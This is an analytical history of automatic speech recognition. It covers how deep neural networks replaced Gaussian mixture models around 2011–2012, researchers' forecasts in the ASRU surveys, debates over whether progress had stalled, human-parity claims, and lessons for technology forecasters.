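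### Where the Switchboard gain came from

Microsoft also ran a series of networks on Hub5'00, a set of test calls from 2000, and changed one thing at a time:

| Acoustic model | WER |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, discriminatively trained | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, single frame | 26.0% |
| Five neighbouring frames added on each side | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers | 17.1% |
| Frames realigned with the new network | 16.4% |
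| About two-thirds of the weights removed | 16.1% |

Replacing the mixtures with a shallow network made recognition worse. The neighbouring frames brought 3.6 points and the extra layers 5.3. The extra layers did not make the network larger. With 11 frames of 39 numbers, seven layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 tied states, it had

429 × 2,048 + 6 × 2,048² + 2,048 × 9,304 ≈ 45.1 million weights

The shallow network had a single layer of 4,634 units and as many weights as the deep one, so depth helped because of how it arranged the weights. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) suggest that the upper layers can reuse the simple patterns that the lower layers detect.

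The Switchboard figures do not fully support Hinton and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gain came from neighbouring frames and tied states. Every model in the table used tied states, so the table cannot show how much they contributed, and depth produced a larger gain than neighbouring frames did. The gains might have differed if Microsoft had made the changes in another order, but depth still looks like one of the main causes. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury put it first in their own list a year later.

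A network with a single hidden layer beat the GMM baseline, with an error rate of 22.4% against 23.6%, once it used tied states and a wide input window. The basic hybrid of 1989 was therefore sound, but the network needed to be far larger. The seven-layer network had about 1,800 times as many weights as Bourlard and Morgan's and learned from about 4,000 times as many frames. But Bourlard and Morgan's network was unusually small. In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) write that modern hybrids typically have 10 to 100 times as many parameters as early ones.

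Networks also used their parameters more efficiently. In a mixture, each frame affects only the few Gaussians close to it, whereas in a network, a large share of the frames help train most of the weights. After pruning, the Switchboard network had 15.2 million weights, about half as many parameters as the GMM system.

IBM got the same gain while keeping Gaussian mixtures. It trained a deep network, compressed its outputs to 40 numbers per frame and used those as input to an ordinary GMM-HMM. On the 50-hour broadcast news task, this system had a WER of 17.5%, the same as the hybrid. Combining this new system with IBM's baseline lowered the WER to 16.4%.

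### Was pretraining necessary?

At first researchers credited pretraining with much of the success. On TIMIT it always helped networks with several layers, and with six layers it cut the phone error rate from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard it reduced errors by less than one percentage point, and by even less with five or more hidden layers. Microsoft also got good results by training a shallow network on labeled data and adding layers one by one.

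According to Deng and colleagues, when there is plenty of labelled speech, pretraining mainly gives the initial weights roughly the right scale, which simpler methods can also do. They admit that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training was so slow that nobody could test each part of the recipe separately. By 2014, Maas and colleagues had reported that networks with random initial weights performed almost identically to pretrained ones.

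The 2012 review was more favourable, reporting that pretraining still improved results, sometimes significantly, and would probably matter more for languages with little transcribed speech. A year later Vanhoucke called pretraining "essentially irrelevant", but he credited it with starting the revival, because the early results justified another look at neural networks. Its main role seems to have been to make deep networks work on a small corpus, where they needed the most help, and so persuade companies with far more speech data to try them.

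### Was the error rate really cut by a third?

The Switchboard baseline was a strong GMM system of its type, with discriminative training, but it recognised each call in a single pass and did not adapt to the speaker. Microsoft's best GMM system did adapt, made several passes and had 2,000 hours of training speech instead of 309. On one part of the 2003 test, its word error rate was 18.6%, compared with 18.5% for the network. On another part, its error rate was lower than the network's, at 25.2% compared with 27.5%.

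Extra data helped that system, so it is fairer to compare systems trained on the same 309 hours. With speaker adaptation and the other refinements, Microsoft's GMM system had a WER of 20.4% on Hub5'00, while the network had 16.1%, which is 21% lower. A fifth is therefore a better estimate than a third of how much deep networks reduced the error rate of the best GMM technology on this task.

Microsoft's first product to use deep networks showed a similar gain. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Knies announced that the company had added them to its service for indexing audio and video. The networks needed no speaker adaptation, and in tests they made 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best GMM systems and took about 30% less processing time.

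A voice search on a phone lasts only a few seconds and gives the recogniser little speech to adapt to, so the relevant comparison is with an unadapted system. Google put a network into the Jelly Bean version of Android in the summer of 2012, and Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, reported that it reduced errors by over 20%. Adaptation also helped less as networks grew. In the studies that Vanhoucke collected in 2013, the gains from adaptation were 15% for a network with 31 million parameters, 7% for one with 45 million and 5% for one with 60 million.

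### Graphics processors and borrowed labels

Most of the work in training a network is multiplying large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs), built for computer games, perform hundreds of such calculations at once, which made training 10 to 100 times faster. Vanhoucke estimated that Google's first experiment, in the summer of 2011, would have taken a year on an ordinary processor.

Even with GPUs, training was slow. Google's 5,870 hours of speech contained 2.1 billion frames. In batches of 200, one pass took more than 10 million updates, each of which depended on the one before. Jaitly and colleagues reported that a pass took about 321 hours, or 13 days, on a single GPU, and described training time as a significant hurdle to wide adoption.

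Running the trained network was also slow at first, because it uses nearly all its weights for every frame, whereas a GMM system can skip the Gaussians of states that the search has ruled out. One system took 1.6 seconds to recognise each second of speech. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using faster processor instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

The networks also depended on the systems they replaced. Backpropagation needs a correct state for every frame, and these labels came from forced alignment with a GMM-HMM. The same system provided the decision trees that defined the tied states and the frame counts used to calculate P(s). In the Bing experiments, labels from a more accurate GMM system always led to a more accurate network.

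Most of Google's training speech had no human transcript, so its GMM recogniser supplied the words as well as the alignment. The researchers kept the recordings with the highest confidence scores and trained a neural network on them. The network made fewer errors than the GMM recogniser that had labelled its data.

This dependence on an existing GMM-HMM recogniser made the change easier for companies, which could keep their dictionaries, language models and search programs and replace only the part that scored the states. A laboratory without a good recogniser would have had to build one first.

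### After the hybrid

The next step was to replace the HMM. In 2015 Google adopted recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next and so do not treat frames as independent. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes their use for a service that had run on Gaussian mixtures since 2009. In September 2015, *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues) announced models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

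A CTC network outputs a label, such as a phone, or a blank at each frame. Training adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct labels over the recording, using a version of the HMM forward algorithm, so it needs no forced alignment. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* reports that CTC phone models could perform as well as HMM systems with context-dependent states.

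End-to-end systems convert sound to text in a single network. *Neural Speech Recognizer* (2016) describes a Google network that outputs whole words without any search. According to its review of previous work, earlier end-to-end networks, which produced words or letters, had performed worse than the phone-based hybrid. End-to-end models became the usual choice for large recognisers in the following years.

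GMM-HMMs remain in use for forced alignment, which finds where each sound starts and ends in a recording whose words are already known. Phoneticians use it to measure vowels, for example. The Montreal Forced Aligner, a free program, trains triphone GMM-HMMs with Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit from 2011. Because EM needs only recordings, transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary, a researcher can train an aligner on an ordinary computer with a few hours of speech, even for languages with too little transcribed speech to train a large network.

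## What did people expect, and what can forecasters learn from it?

Every six years from 1997 to 2021, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield, later joined by Ricard Marxer, surveyed speech researchers at the Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU) workshop about their expectations. Each survey listed possible events and asked respondents to give the year each had happened or would happen, or to answer "never". Twelve events appeared in all five surveys, and later surveys added others. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the combined results.

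The 1997 answers were so gloomy that the workshop's participants agreed not to publish them, after discussing how funding agencies might react. The answers appeared only in 2005, with those from 2003.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median wait, twelve original statements | 13 years | 17 years | 19 years | 10 years | 9 years |
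| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned HMMs | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
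| People create most text by dictation | – | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |

The median wait grew until 2009, though it would have shrunk by six years from each survey to the next if respondents had kept to their dates. In the 12 years between the first survey and the third, the median date moved 18 years later, from 2010 to 2028. In *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, Moore (2011) concluded that the future seemed no nearer than before. The median wait then fell by almost half. In an earlier paper on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer (2016) suggested that the launch of Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 and the spread of deep learning had raised confidence.

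The surveys measure expectations only roughly. They reached only people who attended one workshop and chose to answer, and by 2021 each respondent made up 5% of the sample. Some answers were jokes, such as two from 2003 that dated the end of any need for speech research to 1981 and to the year 10000. In 1997, about 60% of the "never" answers were to two of the original statements, the one about the end of speech research and one predicting that people would buy keyboards because talking to computers made them hoarse. Pessimism did grow, because even without those two statements the share of "never" answers rose from 8% in 1997 to 17% in 2009.

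### The question about HMMs

In 2003, 41% of survey respondents thought that most recognisers would never completely abandon HMMs. In 2009, 29% did, and the median date given for abandoning them was 2033. The deep networks of 2009–2012 transformed the field, but they replaced the Gaussian mixtures, which none of the survey's statements mentioned, and kept the HMM. End-to-end models displaced HMMs only several years later. If most recognisers had dropped HMMs by about 2020, the 2009 median was 13 years late. That is a large error, but anyone in 2009 who expected HMMs to last another five years was right.

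Experience made no difference. In 2009 Moore found no correlation between respondents' optimism and the time they had spent in the field.

Respondents did worse on n-gram language models. In 2003, 47% thought that most recognisers would never stop using them. That share fell to 9% in 2015 and to zero in 2021.

### Predictions about use

Some of the boldest forecasts came from people who sold software. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a dictation company, predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. In 2009, 56% of the ASRU respondents said this would never happen. According to Moore's online timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Bill Gates said in February 2008 that Microsoft expected more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. Both forecasts were wrong. Gates had made a better forecast in 2004, when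 he predicted speech in every device within ten years. By 2014 the main smartphone systems all had voice assistants.

These predictions depended on people's habits as well as on the accuracy of recognisers. The expected date for the flight-booking statement slipped from 2007 in the 1997 survey to 2032 in the 2015 survey, even though recognisers improved greatly, because travellers had found it easier to book on the web. Several respondents made a similar point about other uses, saying that speech might work but people might still prefer a faster or more private alternative. By contrast, voice recognition at home spread once a suitable product existed. Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale in June 2015, several years later than the 1997 and 2003 respondents had expected but earlier than the 2009 respondents had.

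Vague wording also makes the forecasts hard to score. One statement was that more than half of new PCs would have dictation. Read literally, this had probably come true before the 2009 survey, because Windows Vista included speech recognition from January 2007. Yet the median answer in that survey was 2015. Respondents may have been thinking of dictation that people would actually use.

### Did accuracy stop improving in 2001?

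In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in his essay *Rest in Peas*. He argued that accuracy had levelled off at about 80% in 2001, that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that the funders had given up. A year later Microsoft reported its Switchboard result.

The published error rates on telephone conversations were not flat. The first four figures below come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, by Saon, Kuo and colleagues, and the last comes from IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017).

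| Year | Word error rate | Average fall per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | – |
| 2000 | 19.3% | 15% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 6% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 6% |
| 2017 | 5.5% | 17% |

The Switchboard calls in the 2004 evaluation were probably harder than those in the 2000 test, so the table probably understates progress between those years, a period in which Fortner saw no progress. In 2017 a single IBM network got 7.2% of the words wrong on the 2000 calls and 10.1% on the 2004 calls. Part of that gap, though probably not all of it, arises because most speakers in the 2000 test also appear in the training data.

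Fortner's chart helped to create the impression. Econlib (2010), an economics blog, repeated his claim, and a reader named Mark Bahner replied that Fortner had shown a Switchboard curve that ended in 2002 but had left out another curve, which improved until 2004. In March 2005 DARPA cancelled EARS, the programme behind the 2004 evaluation, halfway through its five years. After that there were far fewer public results to plot.

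Fortner was right that progress had slowed, and people in the field had noticed before him. According to Moore's timeline, the consensus at the Eurospeech conference in September 2003 was that current approaches were "running out of steam". At the ASRU workshop that December, the organisers asked a panel whether anything was fundamentally wrong with HMMs.

The replies to Fortner mostly defended the existing technology. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which then sold Dragon NaturallySpeaking, objected that an accuracy figure means nothing until the task is defined. In a comment that kmaclean (2010) copied to the open-source speech site VoxForge, he wrote that dictation by a known speaker into a good microphone was far more accurate than 80%. He also credited Dragon's success to HMMs. The programmer Jeff Atwood sided with Fortner in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, but one of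 his examples showed the technology improving. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which transcribed "a poem by Mike Bliss" as "a poem by like myth". When he repeated the experiment in 2008, after five minutes of voice training, the software got all but two words right.

The reply that proved most accurate came from Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he argued that DARPA had moved its money to interpreting foreign speech and text after the attacks of September 2001, rather than abandoning the field. He also expected that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe. George Dahl, a student at Toronto, went to Microsoft that summer. But Pieraccini gave no date or method, so his forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

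### Was the missing ingredient understanding?

Fortner thought that recognisers would need to understand language first, because the sound of speech does not carry enough information. John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Labs, had made a similar argument in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that people recognise speech because they have "a general sense of what a conversation is about" and can guess the words. He also accused speech researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) recall that the letter infuriated the field and did it considerable harm because of Pierce's position, though they thought many of his criticisms valid.

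A 2009 research agenda by Janet Baker, Li Deng, Nelson Morgan and others seemed to support this view. They proposed "cognition-derived recognition", which would draw on studies of how people process language, and warned that nobody could collect separate training data for every type of speech. Fortner took this as an admission that the statistical approach had reached a dead end. But Morgan had helped build the 1989 hybrid, and Deng soon took up deep networks at Microsoft.

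The move to deep networks was a good test of the idea that better recognition required understanding, because companies replaced the part of their systems that scored the sound and kept their language models. Errors fell sharply without any gain in understanding, which means much of the information the older systems missed was in the sound.

Better guesses about words did later improve speech recognition. In 2015, Saon and colleagues ranked stronger language models as the most important of their improvements. With the same acoustic model, the stronger language models lowered the word error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%. Pierce was right that guessing matters, but the language models still learned to predict words from statistics of word sequences.

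### When did machines match people?

In May 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past results and predicted that speech recognition systems would reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. They took the human error rate to be about 4%, a figure from Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997). They expected to need several orders of magnitude more training data.

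Microsoft announced human parity the following year. Its recogniser had an error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard calls, compared with the 5.9% Microsoft had measured for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family, Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3%.

IBM found these human figures suspiciously high and commissioned its own measurement. Three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech, and a fourth checked their work. The best transcriber's error rate after this check was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so IBM concluded that machines had not caught up with humans.

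The ASRU statement set a lower standard, the *average individual* transcriber. Before the fourth person's corrections, IBM's three transcribers had an average error rate of 5.7% on Switchboard, slightly worse than the machine. On CallHome they averaged 7.9%, and the machine made about 30% more errors than they did. By that standard, machines reached parity by 2017 on calls between strangers, most of whom the system had heard in training, but not on more casual speech. On the narrow reading, the 1997 respondents, with a median of 2020, were closer than those of any later survey. The 2021 respondents still gave 2030, so they probably had a wider range of speech in mind.

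### Did benchmarks hold the field back?

Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, had a different explanation for slow progress. He argued that laboratories had tuned the leading method for years, until it reached a local minimum where any small change made it worse. A better method may exist, but almost any fundamentally new method will at first raise the error rate, and researchers who judge ideas by their error rate will drop it. One of the successful projects he described had an error rate of 130% at one stage, which is possible because inserted words count as errors.

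Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) expanded the argument in a journal article, and the same issue included several replies, among them Jelinek's *Five speculations (and a divertimento)* (1996). Jelinek agreed that engineers should use what they know about hearing and speech production, but cautioned against copying nature too closely, since aeroplanes have wings but do not flap them. In a remark from the same year, quoted in Moore's timeline, he compared HMMs to the wheel, a device already perfect for its task. He thought the real weakness was that nobody knew how to learn an HMM's structure from data.

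In Microsoft's 2011 experiments, a shallow network given only one frame of input did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, which is an example of Bourlard's ridge. A laboratory that stopped at that result would have rejected the method.

The Toronto group had an easier route because it started on TIMIT, where the large laboratories had not yet applied all their refinements. Its first network might have looked like a failure against a fully tuned system. But once the method worked, the shared Switchboard benchmark helped it spread, because other laboratories could see what the gain meant.

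Bourlard's argument also leaves out hardware and data. A group that had ignored error rates and kept enlarging its networks in 1995 would still have lacked the processors and transcribed speech that made large networks work in 2011. The research directions he considered promising had mixed success. End-to-end networks later merged the acoustic and language models, as he had suggested, but decoding modelled on human perception did not become standard.

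### Three lessons for forecasters

One common lesson is that a slowdown reflects the limits of a method, not of the task. Fortner made this mistake when he took the limits of GMM systems for the limits of speech recognition. On his timeline page, Moore rates a recogniser by the level of noise at which a human listener would do equally badly. He estimates that this measure improves by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 overall, which suggests that fast early gains followed by a slowdown are normal.

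But the slower trend was a surprisingly good guide. Extending the 6% annual fall of 2000–2004 to 2015 would have predicted an error rate of 7.9%, and the actual figure was 8.0%, though the match is partly luck because the test calls differed. Extending the faster trend of 1995–2000 to 2015 would have predicted less than 2%. A forecaster in 2004 could have got the 2015 error rate about right without knowing anything about neural networks, as long as they didn't assume that progress would stop.

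The second lesson, that insiders fail to see a replacement coming, holds for only some of them. Dennis Klatt, a leading speech scientist at MIT, told Moore in 1987 that neural networks would lead to nothing. But others identified the weak point years in advance. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005), in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, complained that recognisers still relied, as they had for decades, on a single feature vector from a window of 20 to 30 milliseconds. A wider window later accounted for a good part of the gain from Microsoft's networks. Outsiders did no better on dates. Kurzweil was far too early, and Fortner expected no further progress from the statistical approach. Researchers were much better at finding flaws in their systems than at predicting when someone would fix them.

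The third lesson is that the winning idea may be decades old and lack only the data and computing power to work. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. One of his examples was speech recognition, where HMMs won ARPA's competition in the 1970s and deep learning later took the trend further.

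Sutton's account simplifies the history. Harpy was only partly statistical, and the networks of 2012 still needed pronunciation dictionaries and labels from GMM systems. Later networks needed neither, so his case is stronger over the longer run.

It is hard for forecasters to know which old ideas will eventually succeed. Fortner's essay mentions MindNet, a Microsoft project that tried to work out the meanings of words from a network of dictionary definitions. Microsoft shelved it in 2005, and faster computers did not revive it. The 1989 hybrid had the advantage that a network can keep improving as it gets more units and more training speech, and someone could have tested this at the time. A forecaster would have learned more by measuring that improvement on the largest affordable networks, and estimating when larger ones would become affordable, than by considering the age of the idea.

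All three lessons come from a single case, and people tell the story because the outcome surprised them. People write fewer histories of fields that slowed down and stayed slow. A fair test would list the technologies whose progress had slowed by 2004, regardless of what happened next, and count how many sped up again.
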